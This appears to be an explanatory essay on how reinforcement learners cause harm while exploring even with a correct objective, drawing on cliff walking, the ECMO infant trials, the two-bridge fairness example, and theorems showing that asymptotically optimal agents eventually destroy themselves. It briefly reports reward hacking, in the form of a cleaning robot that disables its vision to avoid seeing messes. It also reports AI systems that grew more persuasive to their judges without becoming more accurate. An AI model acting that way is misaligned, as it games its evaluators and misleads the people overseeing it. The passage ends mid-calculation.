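# How the Learning Process Can Cause Harm When the Objective Is Correct

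## How a correct objective can still lead to harm

A machine-learning system learns by adjusting itself to better meet an objective, which designers usually write as a reward to maximise or a loss to minimise. Objective misspecification means that optimising the objective perfectly would cause harm. Learning-process harm comes from how a system learns when its objective is correct, meaning that perfect optimisation would produce the behaviour people want. For example, a program with the sound goal of curing patients can still hurt some of them while it finds out which treatment works.

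### Learning by acting

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the consequences of its own actions, shows the problem most plainly. The system, called an agent, observes the state it is in, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A formula called the update rule then uses the state, action and reward to change the agent's policy, which is the often probabilistic rule by which it chooses actions, and the cycle repeats. The reward scores only the action the agent took, and nobody tells the agent what the right action would have been.

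The simplest version is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The learner repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value and sees only the chosen option's outcome. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a treatment and sees whether the patient improves, but never sees what the other treatments would have done. The learner therefore needs to explore, which means taking some actions to learn about them rather than because they look best now.

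In a two-option example from the same work, a greedy learner can settle permanently on the worse option. One option always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so its average is 3/4 and it is the better choice. The learner tries each option once, then always picks whichever has the higher average so far. One time in four, its single trial of the better option gives 0. The learner then compares 1/2 with 0, chooses the worse option, and never makes the further trials that would correct the mistake, however long it runs. Foster and Rakhlin attribute the failure to missing feedback, since the greedy learner would find the better option if every round revealed both rewards.

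Regret measures the damage. It is the reward lost by comparison with always acting optimally, added up over all rounds:

Regret = Σ [average reward of the best option − average reward of the option chosen in round t]

In the example, the stuck learner loses a quarter of a point per round, so its regret after T rounds is about T/4. Regret is a running total, so it covers every patient, including those treated before the doctor knows the answer.

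The simplest remedy is a policy called ε-greedy. With probability 1 − ε the learner takes the option that looks best, and with probability ε it picks at random. Foster and Rakhlin bound this policy's regret over T rounds by the sum of two terms. One comes from poor estimates and shrinks as ε rises, while the other, εT, comes from the random choices. With A options, the best choice of ε gives regret that grows roughly as A^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Methods that concentrate their trials on options still in doubt reduce this to about √(AT), and for every algorithm there is some problem on which regret reaches that order. A good exploration schedule, the rule that fixes how much a learner explores and when, can drive the average regret per round towards zero, but it cannot eliminate the regret incurred while learning.

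### Where the fault can lie

All of this takes the reward for granted, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) does not. The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and it sorts them by where in the design process things went wrong. Its running example is a fictional office-cleaning robot.

If a designer writes down the wrong objective, the system does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". For example, a robot rewarded for an environment free of messes might disable its own vision so that it finds none. Better learning makes this problem worse because a more capable robot finds the trick sooner.

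A designer may instead know the right objective, or at least have a way to evaluate it, but find frequent evaluation impractical. The robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers and put aside stray phones. It could decide each case by asking people whether they have lost anything, but it can ask only now and then, and it may extrapolate badly from the few answers it has.

A system with a correct objective, which would behave well if its beliefs were perfect, can still cause harm if it bases decisions on too little data, badly chosen data, or a model too crude to represent the situation. Amodei and colleagues include risky exploration in this category. A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not try a wet mop on an electrical outlet even once. They also include robots that learn their methods in one place and work in another, such as one that uses the harsh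 cleaning materials of a factory floor in an office.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes the 2016 scheme as commonly cited, but compares three of its problems with real uses of AI to find what a classification built around technical design fails to address. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar distinction in newer terms. Goal misspecification means that the goal a developer or user gives a model is an imperfect proxy for the one they intend. In one experiment that the report cites, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them, but their answers were correct no more often. Goal misgeneralisation means that a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. Both terms concern the goals a model ends up with, so neither covers a system that has a sound goal but causes damage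 while learning how to reach it, which the 2016 scheme does cover.

### Cliff walking

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* contains an example in which the objective is correct but the learner keeps falling off a cliff. In Gymnasium's software version, *Cliff Walking*, the grid has 4 rows and 12 columns. The learner starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. It can move up, down, left or right, one square at a time. It loses 1 point for each step. If it steps into the cliff, it loses 100 points and goes back to the start.

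The best route goes up one square, eleven squares to the right along the cliff edge, and down one to the goal. It takes 13 steps and scores −13, with no fall. Perfectly optimising this reward therefore produces what a designer would want, a quick and safe crossing.

Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of values Q(S, A), each an estimate of the total reward to come if the learner takes action A in state S. In the textbook's comparison both also act by the same ε-greedy policy, with 10 per cent of moves random. They differ in one term of the update rule. After the learner takes action A in state S, receives reward R and arrives in state S′, Q-learning changes the table by

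Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [R + γ max Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

where the maximum runs over all actions a available in S′. Sarsa changes it by

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [R + γ Q(S′, A′) − Q(S, A)]

where A′ is the action the learner actually takes next. (The name spells out the sequence S, A, R, S′, A′.) The step size α sets how far each update moves the old estimate. The discount γ, which can make later rewards count for less, equals 1 here.

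The maximum in Q-learning is the value of the best next move, whether or not the learner makes that move. Q-learning is therefore off-policy, because it estimates the value of always taking the best action while following a policy that includes random moves. Sarsa is on-policy because it estimates the value of the policy it follows, including its random moves.

On a square just above the cliff, eight steps from the goal by the best route, moving right is worth −8. Moving up or left is worth −10, because it wastes two steps. Moving down is worth −113, because the learner loses 100 for the fall and must then walk 13 steps from the start. When the learner steps onto this square, Q-learning uses only the best of these values, so its target is −1 − 8 = −9. Sarsa's target depends on which move the learner makes next. The best move has probability 92.5 per cent (the 90 per cent of deliberate moves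 plus a quarter of the random ones), and each of the others has 2.5 per cent. With the same values in the table, Sarsa's target would average about −11.7. Sarsa's targets are lower for the same reason at every square along the edge, and these reductions add up as the updates carry them back towards the start.

Q-learning learns the shortest path, along the edge, and Sarsa learns a longer one through the upper part of the grid. As long as both keep making random moves, Sarsa collects more reward. Each move has a 0.10 chance of being random, and a random move goes down one time in four, so the chance of a fall at each edge square is 0.10 × 0.25, or 2.5 per cent. Over ten such squares, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.975^10, or roughly 22 per cent. At 100 points a fall, the expected loss is about 22 points per attempt. The detour through the top row adds 4 steps.

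A designer who raised the penalty for falling from 100 to 1,000 would get the same path from Q-learning. Q-learning values an edge square by the best move from it, which is never the step down, so the penalty doesn't affect the value of the route, whatever its size. The falls happen because Q-learning evaluates one policy while following another, and changing the penalty doesn't remove that difference.

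Reducing exploration over time does close the gap. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that Sarsa converges to the values of the exploring policy if ε stays fixed, but to the optimal values if ε shrinks to zero while the learner still tries every action without limit. On the rough arithmetic above, the edge becomes the better route even for Sarsa once fewer than about one move in a hundred is random. Simulations in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) increased exploration instead. The more random moves a Q-learning agent made, the worse it did. Even with 30 per cent of moves random, it learned to walk directly above the drop, while Sarsa kept its distance.

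### Three routes to harm

With the rewards held fixed, the walk can go wrong through exploratory acts, through the update rule, or through the data.

The trained Q-learning agent falls only when it takes an exploratory action. Without random moves, it would walk along the edge safely. Amodei and colleagues observe that ε-greedy exploration doesn't try to avoid danger, and that more sophisticated exploration might be worse, because consistently following a bad plan over many steps can do more damage than a single random move. Engineers often write rules by hand to prevent known disasters. For instance, a robot helicopter can override its learned policy and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when there are few possible disasters and the designers know them all, which is less likely for a system that runs a power grid. In a clinical trial, the exploratory actions are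 treatments, and in training a coding agent, they may be commands run on real servers.

The update rule can also cause harm by itself. Q-learning and Sarsa face the same grid, rewards and rate of random moves, but Q-learning falls far more often because its update formula differs by a single term. This is a mild case, since both methods find the best route if exploration fades properly. Other update rules can get stuck on a bad policy, both in bandit problems as small as the one above and in the training of language models.

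A learner can end up with misleading data in two ways. It may gather bad data itself, as the greedy learner did when it stopped collecting evidence about the better option after one unlucky trial. Predictive policing has the same structure when the records that direct patrols depend on where officers went before. The learner may also receive data that do not match the world in which it will act. In Gymnasium's slippery version of the cliff, for example, the player sometimes moves at right angles to the direction it chose. A Q-learning agent trained on the non-slippery grid, then run on the slippery one with its random moves switched off, would still take the path along the edge and would slide off. If it had trained on the slippery grid, its estimates would have reflected the slips, because Q-learning leaves out only the learner's own random moves.

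These routes to harm overlap. A Q-learning agent keeps falling because of both its random moves and the maximum in its update, and exploration is also a way of gathering data. In a real system, the cause of harm is even harder to identify. Nobody can run perfect learning to see what it would have done, so distinguishing harm caused by the learning process from harm caused by a wrong objective requires its own tests.

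The harm can come during training or after it. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* notes that researchers often train Q-learning agents with random moves and then evaluate them without any. By that measure Q-learning beats Sarsa on the cliff, with −13 against −17 if Sarsa has learned to go by the top row, and the result excludes the falls during training. This is the right measure for an agent that trained in a simulator, but for a robot that trained on a real cliff it leaves out all the harm. The agent that moves from firm ground to slippery ground can cross without a fall by the end of training, and the harm begins when people put the finished policy to use.

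## The 1985 trial of a treatment for newborns, and who pays for exploration

Exploration in a clinical trial can kill the patients who get the worse treatment. Doctors at the University of Michigan faced this problem in 1982, when they set out to test extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) on newborns with failing lungs. ECMO is a simplified heart-lung machine. It drains blood from a large vein, adds oxygen through a membrane, warms the blood and returns it to the body, so the lungs can rest for several days. The alternative was conventional care with a ventilator, oxygen and drugs.

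The doctors expected ECMO to save many more infants than conventional care. In earlier use without a comparison group, 28 of 40 dying infants above 2 kg had survived on it. The new trial admitted only infants who, by the team's estimate, had at least an 80 per cent risk of death under conventional care. Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, explain that they felt bound to run a randomised trial but did not want to withhold a lifesaving treatment from half the infants. They chose an adaptive rule, which makes each new infant more likely to be assigned to whichever treatment is doing better.

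### The urn

The rule, randomized play-the-winner, works like drawing balls from an urn:

1. The urn starts with one ECMO ball and one conventional ball.
2. When an infant qualifies, the statisticians draw a ball at random, assign that treatment and put the ball back.
3. If the infant recovers, they add a ball for the same treatment. If the infant dies, they add a ball for the other treatment.
4. Once they have added ten balls of one type, they stop drawing, and every later infant gets the treatment with the better results.

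The urn gains one ball per patient, so it holds i + 1 balls when patient i arrives. *Unbiased estimation for response adaptive clinical trials* gives the resulting formula, which for this trial reads:

Chance that patient i gets ECMO = (1 + ECMO balls added so far) / (i + 1)

If the treatments are equally good, the odds stay near even. If one is much better, its share of the urn grows, but the other's share never reaches zero.

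| Infant | ECMO balls | Conventional balls | Chance of ECMO | Treatment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | ECMO | survived |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | conventional | died |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3/4 | ECMO | survived |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4/5 | ECMO | survived |
| 5 to 9 | 5 to 9 | 1 | 5/6 to 9/10 | ECMO | survived |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 10/11 | ECMO | survived |
| 11 and 12 | no draw | no draw | certain | ECMO | survived |

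Every outcome added an ECMO ball, including the one death. After the second infant, the chance that the next eight draws would all come up ECMO was 3/4 × 4/5 × … × 10/11, which cancels to 3/11, or about 27 per cent. If the last two infants had also been assigned by draw, the chance of all ten coming up ECMO would have been 3/13, but the stopping rule had already ended the drawing.

A result this lopsided was a real risk from the start. If ECMO always worked and conventional care always failed, patient i would get conventional care with probability 1/(i + 1), and the chance that at most one of the first ten patients got it would be about 36 per cent. The rule worked as its designers intended, by steering infants away from the treatment that seemed to be failing.

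All eleven ECMO infants left hospital alive. Three died later, two from congenital conditions that doctors had not diagnosed before treatment and one after a brain haemorrhage that occurred during ECMO.

### Why one death did not settle the matter

Bartlett and colleagues wrote that their study "proves that ECMO improves survival". Many doctors disagreed, because the trial provided a good deal of evidence about ECMO but almost none about conventional care. Ware (1989) recounts the objections in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*. The one infant on conventional care was the sickest in the study. The Michigan team said that such infants had usually died in the past, but did not publish the records behind that claim. Another hospital had reported that all 15 of its infants with a similar condition survived on a modified form of ventilation.

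Another weakness of the design was that it always named a winner, so if the two treatments had been equally good, it would have picked the new one half the time. Statisticians also disagreed about how strong the evidence was. The usual measure is the P value, the chance of a result at least this favourable to ECMO if the treatments were equally good. *On Inferences from Wei Biased Coin Design for Clinical-Trials* (Begg, 1990) reports that an analysis by the statistician L. J. Wei that took the urn into account gave 0.051, while Wei gave a figure of 0.001 for an analysis that ignored the urn. Begg pointed to a more conventional method, which treats the number of deaths and the number of infants on each treatment as fixed. One of the twelve infants died and one received conventional treatment, and the probability that these would be the same infant by chance is one in twelve, or about 0.083.

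Bartlett and colleagues had anticipated the complaint about the missing comparison group. They argued that everything depended on whether the entry criteria identified infants who would otherwise die, and they offered evidence that the criteria did. Two infants who met the criteria but did not enter the trial had died. Of ten more infants who met the criteria after the trial, the eight who received ECMO survived and the two who did not receive it died. This is suggestive, but those ten infants were not randomly assigned to treatment, and the paper does not explain who decided which of them got ECMO.

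### The Harvard and British trials

Ware, a biostatistician at Harvard, and his medical colleagues at two Boston hospitals thought the Michigan evidence was too weak to justify using ECMO routinely, but that ECMO might prove far better than conventional care. Their records showed that 11 of 13 infants with severe persistent pulmonary hypertension, in which too little blood flows through the lungs, had died under conventional care in 1982 and 1983.

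They designed a trial in two phases. In the first, they would randomly assign infants to the treatments in balanced blocks of four. Once either treatment had four deaths, randomisation would stop and all later infants would get the other treatment. The second phase would run until that treatment also had four deaths, or enough survivors to establish that it was better.

The limit of four deaths was a compromise between the infants' safety and the strength of the evidence. Ware's team assumed survival rates of 20 per cent with conventional care and 80 per cent with ECMO. A limit of three would have given a 55 per cent chance of detecting that difference, four gave 77 per cent, and five would have given 84 per cent.

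The trial began in February 1986 and ended in July 1988.

| Phase | Treatment | Infants | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, randomised | conventional | 10 | 4 |
| 1, randomised | ECMO | 9 | 0 |
| 2, not randomised | ECMO | 20 | 1 |

ECMO had saved 28 of 29 infants, and conventional care had saved 6 of 10. At those rates, the regret from giving ten infants conventional care is 10 × (0.97 − 0.60), or about 3.7 lives.

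The evidence was still not overwhelming. Lin and Wei (1989), in *Comment*, recalculated the range of plausible differences in survival with a method suited to the trial's unusual design. They found that, at the 95 per cent level, the advantage of ECMO could be as small as 3.5 percentage points, whereas Ware's method gave a lower limit of 13.1. They also noted Ware's suspicion that the infants in the second phase were sicker, which would have made ECMO look worse than it was.

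*Pediatric ECMO Research* describes a larger British trial in the 1990s that compared conventional care with referral to one of five ECMO centres. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease* reports that a later review pooled four trials and found that 77 per cent of infants survived with ECMO and 44 per cent with conventional care. *The Story of ECMO* (2024) reports that ECMO is now standard practice for severe heart and lung failure at all ages.

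The Michigan urn had therefore picked the right treatment after giving conventional care to only one infant. But *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* cites this extreme imbalance as a motivation for the second trial, in which ten more infants got conventional care and four died. The urn thus shifted part of the risk of exploration from infants in Michigan to infants in Boston.

### Was it right to randomise again?

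The statistician Donald Berry argued in *Comment* (1989) that the Harvard trial should never have taken place. The Michigan results and the historical records, he wrote, already showed that ECMO was better. The investigators expected more deaths under conventional care, so in his view they were sacrificing some infants for information they could have obtained in other ways. He wanted doctors to tell parents everything they knew and let them choose. Most would have chosen ECMO, and researchers could have compared the results with past patients. He also proposed national registries that would record every patient's condition, treatment and outcome. If doctors learned less from all this than from a randomised trial, he wrote, they would have to accept that.

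Ware replied that in 1986 nobody knew that ECMO was better. By his count, doctors had treated only about 100 infants with it by the end of 1985, roughly half of them for the condition in his trial. The treatment was invasive, and his colleagues feared that it would cause brain haemorrhages. Most new treatments that do very well in uncontrolled studies prove no better than the old ones in randomised trials. Early studies of coronary bypass surgery, for example, had exaggerated its benefits. Registries could mislead in the same way, because doctors may choose the patients most likely to recover without being able to say how they recognise them.

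They also disagreed about consent. The Harvard doctors asked permission only from parents whose infants had been assigned to ECMO, and told the other parents nothing about the trial. Berry considered this unethical because it kept potentially lifesaving information from people who could use it. Ware answered that no infant had missed out on ECMO as a result, since the hospitals did not offer it outside the trial. He also said he had wanted to spare parents distress, but conceded that the policy conflicted with being open with families.

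Ware's critics took their best argument from his own statistics. To justify ending randomisation after 19 infants, he assumed at first that ECMO was equally likely to be worse than conventional care, the same or better, then updated those odds on the results. He got a 1 per cent chance that ECMO was worse, 10 per cent that it was the same and 89 per cent that it was better. Another statistician, Royall, pointed out that the same method gives much the same answer for the Michigan trial. For the ten infants whose treatment the urn chose, the figures are about 1, 9 and 90 per cent. The Michigan results came before the Boston trial, so if such odds made it wrong to continue randomising in Boston, it seems to have been wrong to start.

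Ware accepted the arithmetic but said that so little evidence should not decide the treatment of hundreds or thousands of future patients. His objection has some merit, because the calculation assumes that the infants on the two treatments were alike. Nobody can check that when one treatment was given to a single infant, who was also the sickest in the study. The Harvard results also supported his distrust of historical records, which had suggested that about 85 per cent of infants would die under conventional care, when 40 per cent did. With so few infants the gap could be due to chance, but Ware admitted that his team had searched the records for a group with high mortality, which tends to inflate the figure. Berry was nevertheless right about which treatment was better.

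Both men accepted that at some point the evidence makes further randomisation wrong. Midway through the second phase, Ware asked two specialists in newborn care and two biostatisticians to review the trial. They advised him to resume randomising, but he refused.

Hardwick (1989), in *Comment*, identified two quantities needed to calculate the right stopping point. The first is the patient horizon, the number of future patients whose treatment depends on the result, and the second is the weight that a trial should give its own patients compared with future ones. With a long horizon and equal weights, a few deaths now can prevent many later. Berry rejected that trade-off outright. Whether trial patients' lives belonged in the objective is a separate question from how well the urn learned.

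### More balls at the start

Bartlett and colleagues wrote that in retrospect they should have started the urn with two or three balls for each treatment. Lin and Wei agreed that starting with three or more would probably put several early patients on each treatment, because each ball added later would shift the odds less.

Assume that ECMO always succeeds and conventional care always fails. Starting with three balls for each treatment instead of one then reduces the chance that at most one of ten patients gets conventional care from 36 per cent to 13 per cent. The average number who get conventional care rises from 2.0 to 3.1. On these assumptions, a more convincing comparison results in about one more death per trial.

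Lin and Wei also suggested combining the two designs. The first eight patients would enter in balanced blocks, their results would determine the urn's starting contents, and later patients would be assigned by drawing from the urn. Ware preferred to switch directly from even odds to a single treatment. An urn can assign patients at very unequal odds for a long time, and occasionally a patient draws a treatment that everyone by then believes to be worse.

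Few researchers tried either approach. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* says such rules were rarely used for two decades because of the ECMO controversy. One exception, a trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine, used the Michigan rule but added an initial period to prevent a large imbalance.

### Two bridges

Regret is the sum of everyone's losses, so it doesn't show who bore them. In a trial, today's patients bear the burden and later patients benefit. The burden can also fall unevenly on groups that the same system serves at the same time. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) studied this using LinUCB, a standard algorithm for personalising choices such as which news article to show.

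LinUCB describes each available action by a list of numbers, x, which can include facts about the action and about the user. It assumes that the average reward is θᵀx, a weighted sum of those numbers, where the weights θ are unknown but the same for everyone. In each round it estimates the weights from past data and takes the action with the highest score:

Score = θ̂ᵀx + f(t) √(xᵀ Z⁻¹ x)

Here θ̂ is the current estimate of the weights, Z is a matrix that summarises the actions taken so far, and f(t) sets how strongly the algorithm favours exploration. The square root is large when past data provide little information about actions like x. The score is therefore optimistic, because it adds a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated reward. Unlike ε-greedy, which explores at random, LinUCB directs its exploration towards the actions whose rewards are most uncertain.

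Raghavan and colleagues imagined a navigation service that sends drivers over one of two bridges. The majority, 95 per cent of users, can reach only the top bridge. Of the minority, 95 per cent can reach only the bottom bridge and 5 per cent can reach either. The service has a choice to make only for that last group, 1 user in 400, so that group bears all the regret. One bridge gives an average reward of 1/2 and the other gives slightly less, by 1/√T, where T is the total number of users. The best policy for every user is to send those who can reach either bridge over the better one, so a conflict of interest between the groups cannot explain the harm.

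In this setting the uncertainty bonus reduces to f(t)/√n, where n is the number of earlier trips over that bridge. With 10,000 users, the bridges differ by 0.01, and the lowest f(t) that the paper's theorem allows is about 6. After 1,000 users, about 950 have crossed the top bridge and 50 the bottom one, so the bonuses are roughly 0.20 for the top and 0.86 for the bottom. That gap is much larger than the real difference between the bridges, so LinUCB sends drivers who can use either bridge over the bottom one. If the service had only minority users, nearly all its data would come from the bottom bridge, and LinUCB would send the drivers with a choice over the top one.

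If the top bridge is better, the majority's presence therefore hurts the minority. Raghavan and colleagues call this a negative group externality and measure it by minority regret, the part of total regret that falls on minority users. Minority regret grows at least in proportion to √T when LinUCB serves everyone, but stays below a constant when LinUCB serves only the minority. If the bottom bridge is better, the results are reversed and the majority's presence helps the minority.

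The paper proves that no algorithm can work out which case it is in and give the minority the better of the two outcomes. Detecting a difference of 1/√T between two averages takes on the order of T observations, which is all the service will ever have. The data look almost the same in both cases, so any algorithm must often choose the wrong bridge in at least one of them. If the two cases are equally likely, expected minority regret grows at least as fast as √T for every algorithm, including one that ignores the majority's data.

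In the mirror-image case, data from the majority help the minority just as much, so this does not mean that such data are usually harmful. The effects are also small. If LinUCB sends every driver who has a choice the wrong way, the total loss is √T/400, or a quarter of a point for 10,000 users.

### Does the harm last?

*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) calls the two-bridge example "somewhat pathological". Its difficulty depends on a time horizon fixed in advance, because the difference between the bridges shrinks as the planned number of users grows. If the difference stays the same while the number of users grows without limit, the harm disappears, because drivers with no choice keep supplying data about both bridges. The algorithm eventually learns which bridge is better, and minority regret stops growing. Baek and Farias show that in the long run the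 presence of another group never makes a group worse off.

The reply is correct for a service with an unlimited supply of users, but a trial may have only a few dozen patients. For the 12 patients in the Michigan trial, 1/√T is 0.29, and a difference of 29 percentage points in survival is large.

Baek and Farias found another kind of unfairness that does persist in the long run. In their simplest example, group A can use options 1 and 2, and group B can use options 1 and 3. Option 1 is the worst and option 3 the best, with average rewards of, say, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Somebody has to try option 1 often enough to establish that it is bad. Each trial adds 0.2 to total regret if a member of A makes it and 0.5 if a member of B does. A policy that minimises total regret therefore leaves all the testing to A, and B learns that option 1 is bad without having to try it. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2020)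 had already shown, in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, that a learner on its own cannot avoid regret that keeps growing with the logarithm of time, while a free rider that watches another learner explore can keep its total regret below a constant.

Group A is no worse off than if it had learned alone, so there is no negative externality, but it gains nothing from learning together. Baek and Farias propose a policy that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the groups' gains. A group's gain is how much less regret it has than if it had learned alone. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so this rules out any policy that leaves a group with no gain. In a case study on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, their policy spread the gains more evenly across racial and age groups, with a small increase in total regret.

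### When nobody needs to explore

A learner can sometimes avoid causing these harms because ordinary variation between users provides the information it would otherwise need to explore to get. In the earlier two-option example, the greedy learner could permanently abandon the better option after one unlucky trial. But *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (2018) shows that the greedy learner's regret grows only about as fast as √T when small random differences perturb the numbers that describe each action and one set of weights governs all the actions.

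Raghavan and colleagues strengthened this result. Under similar conditions, a greedy learner that updates its estimates in batches does nearly as well as any algorithm could on the same problem, averaged over the possible values of the weights. Its regret grows no faster than about T^(1/3). Its minority regret is also close to the best any algorithm could achieve, with or without the majority's data, so the negative externality nearly disappears.

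Varied data help because the result of each choice then gives the learner information about other choices. If one action's description lies halfway between those of two actions the learner has already tried, the learner can estimate its reward by averaging theirs. The two bridges have no such overlap, so a thousand trips over one give the learner no information about the other.

The same was true of the ECMO trials, where the survival of one infant on ECMO gave no information about conventional care. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* also covers the case where each action has its own unknown weights. In this case, even with varied users, the greedy learner needs a "warm start", a few observations of every action before it begins. For a trial, that means giving each treatment to some patients before anyone knows which is better, as Harvard's first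 phase did and as extra balls in the Michigan urn would probably have done.

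## Why an agent that must learn everything eventually destroys itself

A warm start only helps a learner that can continue after a bad result, which a robot that drives off a real cliff cannot do. The ECMO trials could continue because, although each death was irreversible for the infant, the doctors still had the same two treatments available for the next patient and slightly more information.

Researchers call such a dead end a trap. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes software for demonstrating idealised agents, defines a trap as a state with very low reward and no way out. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that if an agent is certain to eventually act optimally in any environment a computer could simulate, and its real environment meets one further condition, then the agent will eventually be destroyed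 or incapacitated with probability 1. This can happen even when the reward is exactly what the designers want, because the exploration needed to guarantee optimal behaviour eventually leads the agent into a trap.

### A button and a lever

An agent can press a button, which always gives a reward of 1/2, or pull a lever, which it has never tried. In the good world, the first pull gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. In the fatal world, it destroys the agent, and the reward is 0 forever. The agent can't tell which world it is in until it pulls the lever.

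Suppose the designers want a guarantee that the agent will eventually act optimally in whichever world it inhabits. In the good world, an agent that never pulls the lever earns half of what it could, forever, so an agent that meets the guarantee must pull the lever at some point with probability 1. Since the agent cannot tell the worlds apart before pulling the lever, it also pulls it with probability 1 in the fatal world.

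The guarantee also holds in the fatal world. No action earns any reward after the agent is destroyed, so every action is optimal. The guarantee would still hold if the reward after destruction were −1,000 instead of 0, because the best policy from that point would also earn −1,000. Similarly, raising the cliff walker's penalty did not move Q-learning's path away from the edge.

### Three kinds of eventual optimality

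The formal definitions start from the value of a policy π after a history h of actions, observations and rewards. This is a weighted average of the rewards to come:

V^π(h) = (1/Γ) × E[γ_t r_t + γ_(t+1) r_(t+1) + …]

Here r_t is the reward at step t, the weights γ make distant rewards count for less, and Γ is the sum of the weights from step t on. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so values do too. V*(h) is the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same history. The agent's shortfall at step t is D_t = V*(h) − V^π(h). Three definitions then differ in how the shortfall must vanish, and each must hold in every environment of a given class:

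- **Strong asymptotic optimality:** D_t → 0 with probability 1.
- **Weak asymptotic optimality:** (D_1 + … + D_t)/t → 0 with probability 1.
- **Asymptotic optimality in mean:** E[D_t] → 0.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) introduced the first two in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. The weak version lets an agent make serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of its time they take up shrinks to zero. The third requires the agent's shortfall, averaged over all the histories it might experience, to shrink to zero. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that Thompson sampling achieves this. The method draws an environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, then draws again.

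With the button and the lever, all three definitions require the agent to pull the lever. They all compare the agent with the best it could do from its current situation, however it got there. Lattimore and Hutter noted that an agent that walked into an inescapable "hell" would therefore count as optimal. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that an agent that knew the best policy from the start might have taken a different path, and the learner may do much worse than that agent.

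### Why the agent must try everything

Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that must become optimal in every environment whose probabilities a program could compute. These environments can change over time and need not restart after a failure. The agent's real environment belongs to this class and meets a condition they call No Heaven: the agent's value never approaches 1, which would mean near-maximal reward forever. Without this condition, an agent already receiving near-maximal reward could stop exploring.

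The proof for strong optimality is by contradiction:

1. Take any plan of fixed length and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent completes the plan from that situation only seven times in its whole existence.
2. Construct a second environment that matches the real one until the agent completes the plan for the eighth time, and then pays the maximum reward forever. A program can simulate it by adding a counter to the first environment, so the guarantee covers it as well.
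3. The agent never completes the plan an eighth time, so its history is the same in both environments.
4. In the second environment, it keeps passing up a value of 1 while its own value stays lower by some margin. Its shortfall does not vanish, which contradicts the guarantee.

The agent must therefore carry out every such plan infinitely often. If one of them is fatal with probability at least ε each time, the chance of surviving N attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N. With ε at 1 per cent, this bound is about 0.7 per cent after 500 attempts, and it tends to zero as N grows. Exploring less and less often delays the agent's destruction but does not prevent it.

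If only two worlds were possible, the agent could learn which one it was in by pulling the lever once. But when every computable world is possible, no number of harmless pulls can rule out a world in which the next pull brings a reward.

The theorem applies to any event, including the agent's destruction. Each event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent no longer gets recurring opportunities to cause it with some fixed probability. For weakly optimal agents, the result covers opportunities that recur with a positive long-run frequency. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer reach its own destruction, and compare it to a patient in a mental hospital whose staff have taken away the pens. They concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself. An agent in a well-sealed simulator could count as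 incapacitated simply because its designers were careful. The theorem also doesn't limit how long any of this takes, so an agent might survive any particular period of use.

### An agent that stops too soon

A Bayesian agent, by contrast, assigns a probability to each possible world, updates the probabilities as evidence arrives, and follows the policy with the highest expected value. If it initially gives the good world probability p, pulling the lever is worth p and pressing the button is worth 1/2, so it pulls only if p is above 1/2. Its caution therefore depends entirely on its initial beliefs. At p = 0.3 it never pulls, and if the good world is the real one, it forgoes half the available reward forever. At p = 0.6 it pulls, even though it estimates a 40 per cent chance of destruction.

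The best-known idealised agent of this kind is Hutter's AIXI, which considers every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter report that Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI eventually stops exploring, which disproved Hutter's conjecture that it was weakly asymptotically optimal.

Cohen and colleagues use a simpler agent to illustrate how this happens. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives either 0 forever, or 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the second action always giving 0, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to its reward being 1 from step i on (1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1). Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's.

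At step 0, trying the second action once is worth at least

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

which beats the 0.5 from the familiar action, so the agent should explore. Now suppose that it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that the action never pays rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

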